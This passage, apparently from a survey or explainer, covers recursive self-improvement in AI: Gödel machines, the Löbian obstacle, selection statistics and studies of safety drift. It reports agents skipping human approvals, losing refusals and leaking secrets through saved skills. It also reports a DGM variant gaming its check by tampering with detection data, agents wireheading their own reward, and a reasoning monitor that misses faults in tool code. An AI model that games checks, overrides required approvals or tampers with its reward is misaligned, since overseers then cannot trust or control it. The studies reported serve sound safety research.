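A scaffold can only make better use of abilities the model already has. Other systems change the model's weights, usually by generating their own training material. In STaR, a method from 2022, a language model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers and is then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Chess and Go programs have improved through self-play, in which they learn from games against themselves. In these cases, people design the learning algorithm, and it stays the same. STOP and DGM instead rewrite the surrounding program and leave the weights unchanged.

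A system could in principle do both by rewriting the code that trains its model. The DGM researchers left this for later because training a large model takes so much computation. AI companies have that computation, and their models already help build the next generation. People often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean the point at which an AI system could design and train its own successor without human help.

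*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published in June 2026, reports that as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase. In a standard test, Claude models have to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The 52-fold figure depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and does not mean that Anthropic trains its large models 52 times as fast.

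Claude does less well at deciding what to work on. Favaro and Clark asked models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But where the researcher had made a good choice, that copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark conclude that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

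If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. Anthropic has already found that human review of code is a bottleneck, and it has added an automatic reviewer, also based on Claude, that reads changes before they enter the codebase.

By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026),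 Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

Companies define recursive self-improvement differently, and some count any use of AI feedback to improve a model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a form of it has existed for years, because researchers use each generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, was more worried about the growing share of work that AI does. AI works much faster than people, so he expects development to speed up as that share increases.

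## Which changes to accept, and whether self-change has a limit

DGM and ELITE accepted almost any new version that still worked. The strictest rule researchers have proposed requires a mathematical proof that a change is worth making.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a computer that would apply this rule to all of its own software. Nobody has built a complete one. The design has four main parts:

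- A problem solver deals with the outside world. It can be any existing learning program, even a poor one.
- A utility function measures success, typically as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
- A set of axioms describes the hardware, the initial software, the cost of each operation and whatever the designers know about the environment. It also contains the usual rules of logic, arithmetic and probability.
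- A proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile.

The machine replaces its program only after proving a statement of this form, where u is expected utility:

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the current program)

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the current program might still find, because that program would keep searching. Suppose a rewrite would save 10 hours of computing but delete the proof searcher. If one more hour of searching would produce a rewrite that saves 30 hours, waiting would save a net 29 hours, so the statement about the first rewrite is false. Schmidhuber therefore calls every change the machine makes globally optimal. The proof also covers later changes, because the value of a new program depends on how it will rewrite itself.

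This optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial method of searching. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms do not contradict one another, but consistent axioms can still be false. If the invoice system had a false axiom that the bank's statement lists every payment, it could validly prove that checking for missing payments wastes time. The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove, so it may remain far worse than the best possible program.

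Some useful changes may be impossible to prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms of this kind, if it includes arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Rice's theorem seems to imply that only trivial improvements are provable, but Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite ranges of inputs, while a real machine handles a limited number of events while it runs.

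A lack of exact knowledge is probably the bigger obstacle in practice. To prove that a new prompt leads to more correct matches, the invoice system would need axioms about how customers write payment references and how the language model responds to them. It would not need those axioms to prove that a subroutine gives the same results in half the time. The machine only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either.

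Finding a proof can also take an impractically long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If a suitable program consists of 20 instructions from a set of ten, its share is one part in 10²⁰, so the search could take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program. Schmidhuber's proof that the search has an optimal order of complexity doesn't rule out such a delay, because that measure ignores constant factors, however large.

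Language models can guess proofs much faster than a blind search can find them. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in language models and verification makes it worth requiring a proof with each self-modification. These proofs would establish properties of the system, which is a more modest aim than proving higher utility. The firm could require a proof that each new version never calls the bank's payment function, and test whether it matches invoices better.

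### The Löbian obstacle

A proof-based rule has a problem when the new version will also rely on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They modelled "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats.

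Suppose the old version of a system acts only when its proof system T proves that the action serves its goal, and the new version follows the same rule with the same T. The old version can't check each of the new version's future actions in advance, particularly if the new version is better at finding good ones. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced a paper on this kind of reasoning about a successor, which it called Vingean reflection. Instead of checking each action, the old version seems to need a general principle that whatever T proves is true.

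Löb's theorem rules out a proof of that principle within T. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ itself. The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and means "if T proves this sentence, then φ is true":

1. If T proves ψ, then T can also prove that it has proved ψ. Combining the two gives a proof of φ.
2. T can follow this reasoning, so T proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
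3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". So T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ is true".
4. That statement is ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
5. T can prove that it has done so, and step 3 then gives φ.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". If T could prove that all its theorems are true, it would prove in particular that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove that all its theorems are true. So the invoice system can't prove in T that every matching program its successor proves correct will be correct, even if this is true.

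A Gödel machine seems to face the same difficulty whenever the value of a rewrite depends on what the new program will later prove. It may avoid this for a simple speed-up if it can show that the old and new programs would find the same proofs.

The simplest workaround is to let each version use a weaker proof system than the one before. Starting from a system T₀, we can build T₁ by adding the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, then build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. A version that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. But each version can prove less than its predecessor, and after 100 rewrites the AI reaches T₀, where the sequence ends.

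Parametric polymorphism replaces the fixed number with an unspecified one, κ. Each version proves that its actions are safe for κ steps, and relies on its successor being safe for κ − 1 steps. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a LessWrong discussion, explains that such an agent never learns anything about the value of κ and can always approve an agent like itself. However, a proof for κ steps guarantees less than a proof for all future steps.

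Other proposals change the notion of proof or belief. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) uses "assertibility", a weaker notion than truth, and allows the second agent to think but not to act. For a system that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the three principles that lead to Löb's theorem when sentences can refer to themselves. Applied to knowledge, the principles are that an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, knows that it knows something whenever it does, and knows everything its logic can prove. The paper constructs two logics that avoid the theorem. Any such logic has to weaken at least one of the principles or restrict self-reference, and standard models of rational agents rely on all three.

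Agents that reason with probabilities do not need certainty about their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that the obstacle does not apply to such agents. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties over time. Maximising expected utility is closer to how a practical system would have to decide, but a high expected value can't rule out every harmful change the way a proof could.

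Even an agent that can rely on its successors may never make a change if making it later would be just as good. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists this "procrastination paradox" among the obstacles to self-improvement. If the invoice system can prove that next month's version will fix the currency converter, it may leave the job to that version, which can leave it to the next version for the same reason.

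### When the best score is luck

Most systems avoid these problems by accepting changes that score well on tests. But suppose the invoice system writes 80 versions of itself that are all equally good. Each would complete 60% of tasks in the long run, and the firm scores each on 60 tasks. The standard deviation of a score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 60) ≈ 6.3 percentage points

The highest of 80 independent scores is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring version therefore scores about 75%, or 45 of 60 tasks, although it is no better than the others. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one version scores 70% or more. With 1,000 equally good versions, the highest score would be about 80%.

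Adding tasks helps slowly, because the standard deviation falls only with the square root of the number of tasks. With 600 tasks, the best of the 80 would still score about 65%. Testing the winner on 60 held-out tasks would correct the estimate, bringing its average score back to 60%. But this works only if the firm chooses the version before using those tasks. If it tested ten equally good finalists on 60 held-out tasks each and picked the best, the winning score would average about 70%.

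Luck also affects systems that compare one new version at a time with the current one. If a system accepted any child that outscored its parent on 60 tasks, and the two scores varied independently, it would accept about 46% of changes that have no effect and about a quarter of those that lower the true success rate from 60% to 55%.

A lucky score can also block real progress. If the parent has a true success rate of 60% but a recorded score of 75%, a child with a true rate of 68% has only about a 9% chance of beating that score. The system should therefore retest the parent alongside the child, preferably on the same new tasks.

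### Undoing changes that did not help

A system can also accept a change provisionally and undo it if results disappoint. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, developed the success-story algorithm for this purpose. The system keeps a record of what each change replaced. At certain checkpoints, it calculates the average reward per unit of time since the start and since each surviving change. These averages must rise from each change to the next:

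R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

Here t is the current time, t₁ and t₂ are the times of the surviving changes, and R is the total reward up to a given time. If the order does not hold, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again.

Suppose the invoice system saves the accountant 10 hours a month for the first four months, 14 hours a month for the four months after change A, and 12 hours a month for the four months after change B. At the end of the year, the average monthly saving is 12 hours since the start, 13 since A and 12 since B. The algorithm undoes B and keeps A.

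The timing of the checkpoint affects which changes survive. If the first check came four months later, after a change C had raised the savings to 18 hours a month, the averages would be 13.5, 14.7, 15 and 18, and all three changes would survive, including B. Keeping B may be right, because it may have made C possible, and the algorithm is meant to credit changes that prepare for later success. DGM's archive serves a similar purpose by keeping versions that score worse than their parents.

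The success-story algorithm measures reward as the system runs, so it has no comparison group. If customers started quoting their invoice numbers more carefully just after change B, the algorithm would attribute the improvement to B. Restoring old code also can't undo a payment reminder already sent to the wrong customer. Schmidhuber describes the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory, since the success-story algorithm only measures whether past changes were useful.

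### Changes that weaken the ability to learn

Held-out tests can correct a lucky score, but a system may also become so flexible that fitting its data is little evidence of how it will handle new cases. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; first titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*) studies when this happens. The tension in the earlier title is that a change can raise the score a system uses to judge its changes while weakening its ability to learn from limited data.

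Their measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For a family of rules that answer yes or no, it is the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. Consider rules for accepting payments that fall short of the invoice:

| Family of rules | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Accept any shortfall up to one chosen limit | 1 |
| Accept shortfalls within one chosen range | 2 |
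| Accept shortfalls within any of k chosen ranges | 2k |
| Accept shortfalls within any number of chosen ranges | Unlimited |

A system that adds a new range for every exception can reproduce all the accountant's past decisions, even if she made them by tossing a coin. Matching them is therefore no evidence that it will handle the next payment correctly.

Wang and colleagues use a standard definition, under which a family of rules is learnable if, for any required accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough whatever the source of the data. They prove that the union of all the families a system could reach under its own acceptance rule is learnable if and only if the union's VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples there is a larger set of cases on which the system could fit any pattern, so no fixed number is enough for every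 source.

It is important to limit the union of all the rule families a system can move among. A family with only one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but a system that can move among unlimited such families can still fit anything. Changing the order in which a system tries its rules doesn't change the union, but adding memory or tools may enlarge it. If the union is infinitely flexible, a better learning algorithm can't restore the guarantee.

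The theorem does not show that self-improvement normally destroys learning. To show that, Wang and colleagues assume that the system's utility includes a bonus for capacity itself, and that the system can always find a change that adds capacity without fitting the current data worse. A system rewarded only for test results might never add capacity in this way, but a test-based rule does not prevent it unless capacity is capped.

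Their remedy, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a change only if it meets both conditions:

- New error rate ≤ old error rate − (2ε + τ), with both rates measured on separate validation data.
- The new version stays within a family of rules that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

Here ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any rule in the family, and τ is the real improvement required. The acceptance rule subtracts ε twice because both measured error rates may be off by that much. With high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. If the system starts with a 10% error rate, the best rule in the family has 2%, and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most eight changes.

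The margin ε covers every rule in the family at once, so the system can reuse the same validation data for many decisions. This holds only if the family, K and the margins do not depend on that data. Otherwise, the system needs fresh data or a method for reusing the data safely.

The data requirement is a serious practical problem. ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With K = 10, δ = 5% and a constant factor of one, 400 invoices give ε ≈ 18 percentage points, so a change would have to lower the measured error by more than 36 points to be accepted. Reducing ε to one point would take about 130,000 invoices, or 27 years of the firm's business.

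The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent and come from a source that does not change, which a new bank format would violate. The analysis considers one kind of change at a time, so a system that changes several parts together needs a cap on what they can do in combination. Wang and colleagues say that finding a computable measure of capacity that remains valid when changes combine is an open problem. They also acknowledge that large neural networks often work far better than worst-case bounds suggest, so a system can lose the guarantee and still work.

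Any real computer has finite storage, which limits the system's capacity. If the system's code must fit into 10 kilobytes, its VC dimension can't be much above 80,000, the number of bits. But that limit is far too high to be useful when the data is only a few hundred invoices. The useful comparison is between the range of changes the system can make and the amount of data available.

The guarantee also fails if the system can change the Two-Gate rule, because a looser rule would let it accept more changes that raise its utility. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the rule fixed, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the cap. They do not claim to have settled who or what would guard that last requirement.

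*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human correction. Training on human judgments and other safety measures are also learning or control signals, and they help only if a limited number of corrections carries over to new cases. If the invoice system became too flexible, the accountant could correct twenty bad matches without improving the system's matches on other invoices. This is a possible consequence of the theory, but the theorem gives no estimate of how likely it is in current systems.

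### When an agent would keep its goals

A system may change its goals even as it gets better at its work. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Tom Everitt and co-authors, found that whether an agent does this depends on how it evaluates the future.

Suppose the invoice system's utility function counts the real mismatches it reports, and the system could replace this function with one that always returns the maximum score. If the system evaluates each future moment with the utility function it will have then, it will rate the replacement highly, because every future score will be perfect. Everitt et al. call such agents hedonistic and warn that they may end up acting only to survive.

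An agent keeps its goal if it judges the future by its current utility function and takes into account how changing that function would affect its later behaviour. The invoice system would then predict that it would have no reason to look for mismatches after the replacement. It would reject the change because that outcome is bad by its current standard, so the designers do not need to penalise self-modification. Schmidhuber reaches a similar conclusion for the Gödel machine, which can replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

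Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that, under some common assumptions, agents would choose not to modify their utility functions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats the argument for an agent with unlimited resources that changes itself only for a strict gain. Such an agent already chooses the best action in every situation, so no change can increase its expected utility. A real system can gain a great deal from faster or better code, so this version of the result does not suggest that it would leave its code unchanged.

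These results depend on assumptions that current systems do not meet. Everitt and his co-authors assume that the agent knows how its actions will modify it, but a language model may rewrite a prompt without foreseeing the effect. A language-model agent also has no explicit utility function that it consistently maximises. Its goals depend on its training, its instructions and the information it has stored, and changing any of them may alter what it does.

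Keeping a goal is also desirable only if the goal is good. If the firm had mistakenly told the system to minimise the number of reported mismatches, a system that perfectly preserved its goal would have reason to reject the firm's correction too. Everitt and his co-authors similarly note that protection against self-modification helps little when the original utility function is bad.

Yampolskiy is less optimistic that goals would survive. He argues that sufficiently capable self-improving systems would choose to "wirehead", that is, to stimulate their own reward directly. The disagreement depends largely on what the system values. A system that values the reward signal achieves its goal by tampering with the signal, while the results of Everitt and his co-authors apply to one that values correct reports and can recognise that tampering would not produce them.

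### Whether self-improvement can continue without limit

Yampolskiy collected many arguments against unlimited self-improvement. The most certain are about physics and the problems a system has to solve. Computers need matter and energy, and the speed of light limits how fast signals can travel. Some problems have no general solution, while others, such as checkers, have a perfect solution that leaves nothing to improve. But Yampolskiy thinks current systems are probably very far from such limits, so the limits would not prevent a system from becoming much more capable than people.

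Some of the logical arguments are weaker. In one, a program that can't solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it. Yampolskiy counts the rewriting as part of the original program's solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The contradiction arises only because "can" has two meanings. Before the invoice system writes a currency converter, it can't convert francs as it is, but it can become able to by writing the converter.

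Another argument comes from Matt Mahoney, who showed that the information in the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than log n. If a program rewrites itself without any input, we can describe its thousandth version by giving the original program and the number 1,000, which adds only about ten bits. But a system that reads test results and bank statements receives new information. Even without new information, a program can be very capable, since little information can be enough. For example, a short program can play some games perfectly.

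Testing and hidden errors are more immediate problems. A change that improves a system's chess may make its poker worse, so what counts as an improvement is not always clear. A system would also have to test abilities above its own level, which may be impossible when nobody knows the right answers. Yampolskiy warns that bugs too small to affect current results can accumulate across versions. But later versions may also fix old bugs, so the total won't necessarily keep growing.

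He also suggests that a system may be unable to understand itself, much as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and that self-understanding could become harder as the system grows more complex. Later experiments have weakened this objection. DGM and Hyperagents found useful changes by editing and testing copies of their code, without needing to understand the language model inside them. These results do not show that the same approach would work for redesigning the model itself.

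The speed of improvement depends on how much each gain helps to produce the next. Suppose the first round improves a system by g, and each later round brings k times the gain of the round before. If k is below 1, the total gain can never exceed

g + kg + k²g + … = g / (1 − k)

Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs faster and then works on itself. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing. Here k, the ratio of each gain to the one before, is 0.15, so the total gain would be about 24% however often the process repeated. If k were 1, the system would keep improving by the same amount each time, and if k were above 1, its gains would grow.

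The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that small improvements could eventually lead to superintelligence. Yampolskiy notes that the argument depends on the assumption that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. Critics can accept the reasoning and still doubt this assumption, because the easiest improvements usually come first and later ones may be much harder to find.

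In 2013, Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and their co-authors proposed a more restricted approach called bounded recursive self-improvement. According to Yampolskiy, they described a self-improving system as a collection of elements that can create one another, so that the system maintains and updates itself. A system with "bounded autonomy" also contains elements that it can't modify. This limits which parts can change but doesn't set a maximum level of ability. Nivel and Thórisson had earlier argued that self-programming must rely on experiments, because proving every change correct is intractable.

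In most of the systems that have worked so far, people set fixed tests or a fixed rule for selecting versions. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026) found that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. It identifies the quality of feedback, interactions between changes and independent validation as the main constraints.

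Rising scores alone would not show that improvement is accelerating, since a system can keep improving while each gain is smaller than the last. Researchers would need to find larger gains in later rounds than in earlier ones, on fresh tasks and with the same amount of computing in each round. They would also need a frozen improver for comparison. Even then, a few rounds of growing gains would not show that k stays above 1 once the easy improvements have run out.

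## What happens to safe behaviour as the system changes

An acceptance rule protects only the behaviour its tests measure. If the invoice system keeps every change that helps it match more payments, it may keep one that makes it write off differences without asking the accountant. Safety drift is the loss of safe behaviour through a system's own accumulated changes, without an attacker. It can happen even in a system whose goal never changes, if the lost safeguard was not part of that goal.

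### Four routes

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looks for drift away from safe behaviour in four parts of an agent: the weights of its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the order in which it calls models and combines their answers). The feedback that guides changes to these parts usually measures only how well the agent did the task, so a change that makes the agent faster but less careful counts as a success.

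The experiments on weights included Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Every model that trained on its own material gave safe answers less often afterwards, even when that material contained nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues repeated the Absolute-Zero training on two models, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually over the 200 steps. In a separate test, an agent that operates a computer lost its earlier habits of refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites after it trained on tasks based on its own recent failures.

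Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. A coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests was 99.4% before this and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Accumulated memory can also make an agent less safe suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved about as safely as at the start until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and by round 60 it had become much less safe. Each check used only ten test questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the agent's logs support the explanation that it was granting refunds to get good ratings.

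For tools, the researchers wrote 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archives. The second was similar but contained a hidden risk, such as an archive that tries to write files outside its folder. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. Some of these failures came from faulty tools, and others from agents skipping a necessary check when using a sound tool. The figure doesn't separate the effect of reusing tools from ordinary bad coding, since a model might write the same faulty code even if it started from scratch.

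In a clearer example of unsafe reuse, an agent took a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

The workflow test used AFlow, which searches for better agent programs. Over 20 rounds of improvement on coding problems, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow produced three answers and selected one, favouring detailed answers, so it could pick working malicious code over a harmless imitation.

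Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. A safety instruction in AFlow's selection step raised that system's rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its original level.

### How a shortcut becomes a habit

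Suppose the firm requires the accountant's approval before the system writes off any difference above two euros. On the last day of March, one payment is €40 short, the accountant is unreachable and the report is due. The system writes off the €40 without approval and finishes on time, and the manager rates the report highly. The system then saves a skill called "closing the month on time", which includes writing off small differences without waiting for approval.

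In April the accountant is at her desk, but the system finds the skill by its name and follows it. Nobody told the system to skip approvals, and the skill contains no note that March was an exception.

For the shortcut to cause harm again, the system must write it into a skill and retrieve that skill for a later task, and the agent must follow it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) measured these steps separately. Its test environment erases everything between tasks except the agent's skill library, so any lasting change in behaviour must come through the library.

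The experiment used 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each sequence, the agent alternated between groups of three malicious tasks and groups of three related harmless ones until it had done nine of each kind, and the system updated its skills after every group. The agent then did three more harmless tasks in a new session with the finished skill library. In one typical case, a user asks for a script that sends files containing secret settings to an outside address, and asks for it to be saved as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the one that leaks the files.

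The study covered 21 combinations of four agents and six methods for updating skills, all with the same language model. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. On average, 13.1% of the final tasks led to harm. In 15 of the 21 combinations, the agent completed more of the harmless tasks with skill updates than without them. A firm that compared methods only by completed work could therefore choose a dangerous one.

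An attacker wrote nine of the tasks, so this is not pure safety drift. When Mao and colleagues replaced those nine with harmless tasks, average harm fell to 1.5%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an unsafe success can persist than that ordinary work often produces one. Still, a few malicious tasks may be enough to raise the rate of harm. In two combinations they examined more closely, harm occurred in 16.0% of final tasks with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine.

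The proposed remedy, SafeEvolve, checks a skill when the system writes it and again when a later task uses it. A language model reads each new skill, estimates its risk and marks unsafe passages. A second step may delete or narrow those passages but never add text. Retrieval then favours useful, low-risk skills, and SafeEvolve removes from the library any skill that keeps contributing to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a set of harmless tasks.

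The comparison used one agent, OpenClaw, with two methods for updating skills. The percentages refer to the final tasks:

| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's procedure, with only usefulness as a signal | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing set of security rules | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
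| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve was clearly the best at keeping unsafe skills out of use, but it also completed less work. Its advantage in preventing harm is much less certain, because in 150 final tasks each, SafeEvolve caused harm in six, SecureClaw in seven and SafeEvolve-UP in eight. On these figures, the simpler SecureClaw offered the better balance between safety and useful work.

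### Whether self-change caused the failure

An agent that does something unsafe after changing itself might have done it anyway. The benchmark *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) therefore paired each self-changing agent with a copy that could not change. It also used no attacker. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with 89 files of emails, appointments, health records and other data.

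Each of the 48 sequences began with ordinary tasks that encouraged the agent to be quicker, more complete or more consistent. Depending on the sequence, the agent could change its operating instructions, its memory, or its tools and skills. The experimenters then switched off self-change and gave the changed agent and an unchanged copy tasks in which the new habit could do harm. They counted a failure only if the changed agent acted unsafely, the unchanged copy acted safely, and a language model judged that an earlier change had contributed.

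With three models and 720 safety tests, the changed agents failed 316 times and the unchanged agents never did. These counts are misleading as an estimate of the risk because an automatic search had revised the tests up to five times each to find versions that the changed agent would fail and its unchanged copy would pass. Across all the versions tried, changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and unchanged agents failed 833 times (24%).

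The difference of eight percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from tasks that the search had steered towards failure. The study therefore shows that self-change can cause unsafe behaviour without an attacker, but it does not show how often this would happen in normal use. It also links the failures only to self-change as a whole. To link them to one skill, the experimenters would need to compare the agent with a copy that lacked only that skill.

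In the selected tests, agents failed 56% of the time when they changed their tools and skills, 39% when they changed their operating instructions, and 37% when they changed their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when the caller asked, though it should have removed them by default. Changes to instructions often turned advice for one task into a rule for all future tasks. When agents changed their memory, they tended to keep a fact but lose the note about where it applied.

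Das and colleagues also tried to catch these failures with a monitor that read the model's written reasoning before the model acted. In tests with one model, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from tools and skills. An agent's reasoning about calling a tool can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code. For the invoice system, someone would have to inspect the currency converter as well as the reasoning of the agent that calls it.

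### Why a known failure stays in use

An unsafe version of a system can still run after it has been found. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied programs that must check permission before they act. They had language models repeatedly rewrite these programs to make them cheaper to run, and used a separate record to check whether each program had acted without permission. A program that refused everything did not count as correct.

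Suppose a program sends payment reminders for invoices. At first, it looks up the accountant's approval before every reminder. A rewritten version stores the approval and looks it up again only when the approval record changes, which saves time and passes every test. Later, the firm lets its sales manager withdraw approvals through a separate list. The original record doesn't change when she does this, so the program keeps sending reminders without permission.

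The experimenters introduced a change of this kind after four rounds of rewriting. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had improved, 22 became unsafe, although all had passed every earlier test. Programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work, and those by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original program also stayed correct because it still checked every time.

Whether the unsafe programs stayed in use depended on which versions had to pass the new tests. The table shows the state of 72 histories six rounds after the change:

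| What had to pass the new tests | Unsafe programs in use | Unsafe on further combinations of events |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since old results still counted | 22 | 23 |
| Only the version chosen for editing | 22 | 23 |
| Only the version chosen to run | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

A second experiment used parts of the DGM and of OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system. In 22 of 48 histories, scores from before the change kept an unsafe program at the top of the ranking even after 100 edits, although the archive already contained a correct one. Ranking the same archives by current test results led the system to choose a correct program in all 48 histories. However, six of those 48 choices were still unsafe on independently written tests, so the new ranking's reliability depends on the quality of the tests behind it.

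Unsafe behaviour can also persist because a system keeps its current version when every proposed replacement fails. This rule is sensible if the current version still works. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 of the 84 attempts, the current program and both proposed replacements failed. Keeping the current program left unsafe behaviour in place all 14 times, while going back to the original ended it every time.

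Repairs also worked better when they started from the original program rather than the failed version. Three other models edited 42 failed programs for six rounds. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models had edited the failed version, compared with only one when they had edited the original. The gap varied a lot between models and was largest for Qwen3 Coder.

In a larger set of experiments, two approaches ended with fully correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average. One tested every version completely, and the other went back to an older version that passed the current tests. The 43% figure leaves out the cost of testing, which could exceed the savings if a program runs only a few times. This could easily apply to the firm's program, which runs once a month.

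These experiments had advantages that the firm may lack: a correct starting program, exact rules about permission, and tests that could detect most violations. If the firm's first invoice program was already based on a misunderstanding of the request, going back to it would restore that error.

### Reward hacking during self-modification

Reward hacking in a task program spoils one result. In a self-modifying system, the altered code can become the parent of later versions.

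*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) reports this problem in its own runs. The system's task was to correct a fault in which the language model described using tools that it had not used. One version made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect score after only two changes without correcting the fault. It had interfered with the information that the check needed to detect the fault, despite an instruction to leave that information alone. Such cheating was more common when the agents could see the code of the checks.

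They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents from their main experiments. Still, the case shows that a system can defeat a check by changing something the check depends on, without editing the check.

Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that later versions of a self-modifying agent can inherit faults planted in its tests, and often keep them after further evolution on clean tests.

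### Ways to limit the changes

Developers can limit self-modification in several ways, each with its own cost:

| Limit | What it can prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and selection that the system can't edit | Higher scores from an easier test | People have to keep the tests current |
| Sandbox | Harm to real files, accounts and networks during tests | Someone has to build and check the isolation, and tests are less realistic |
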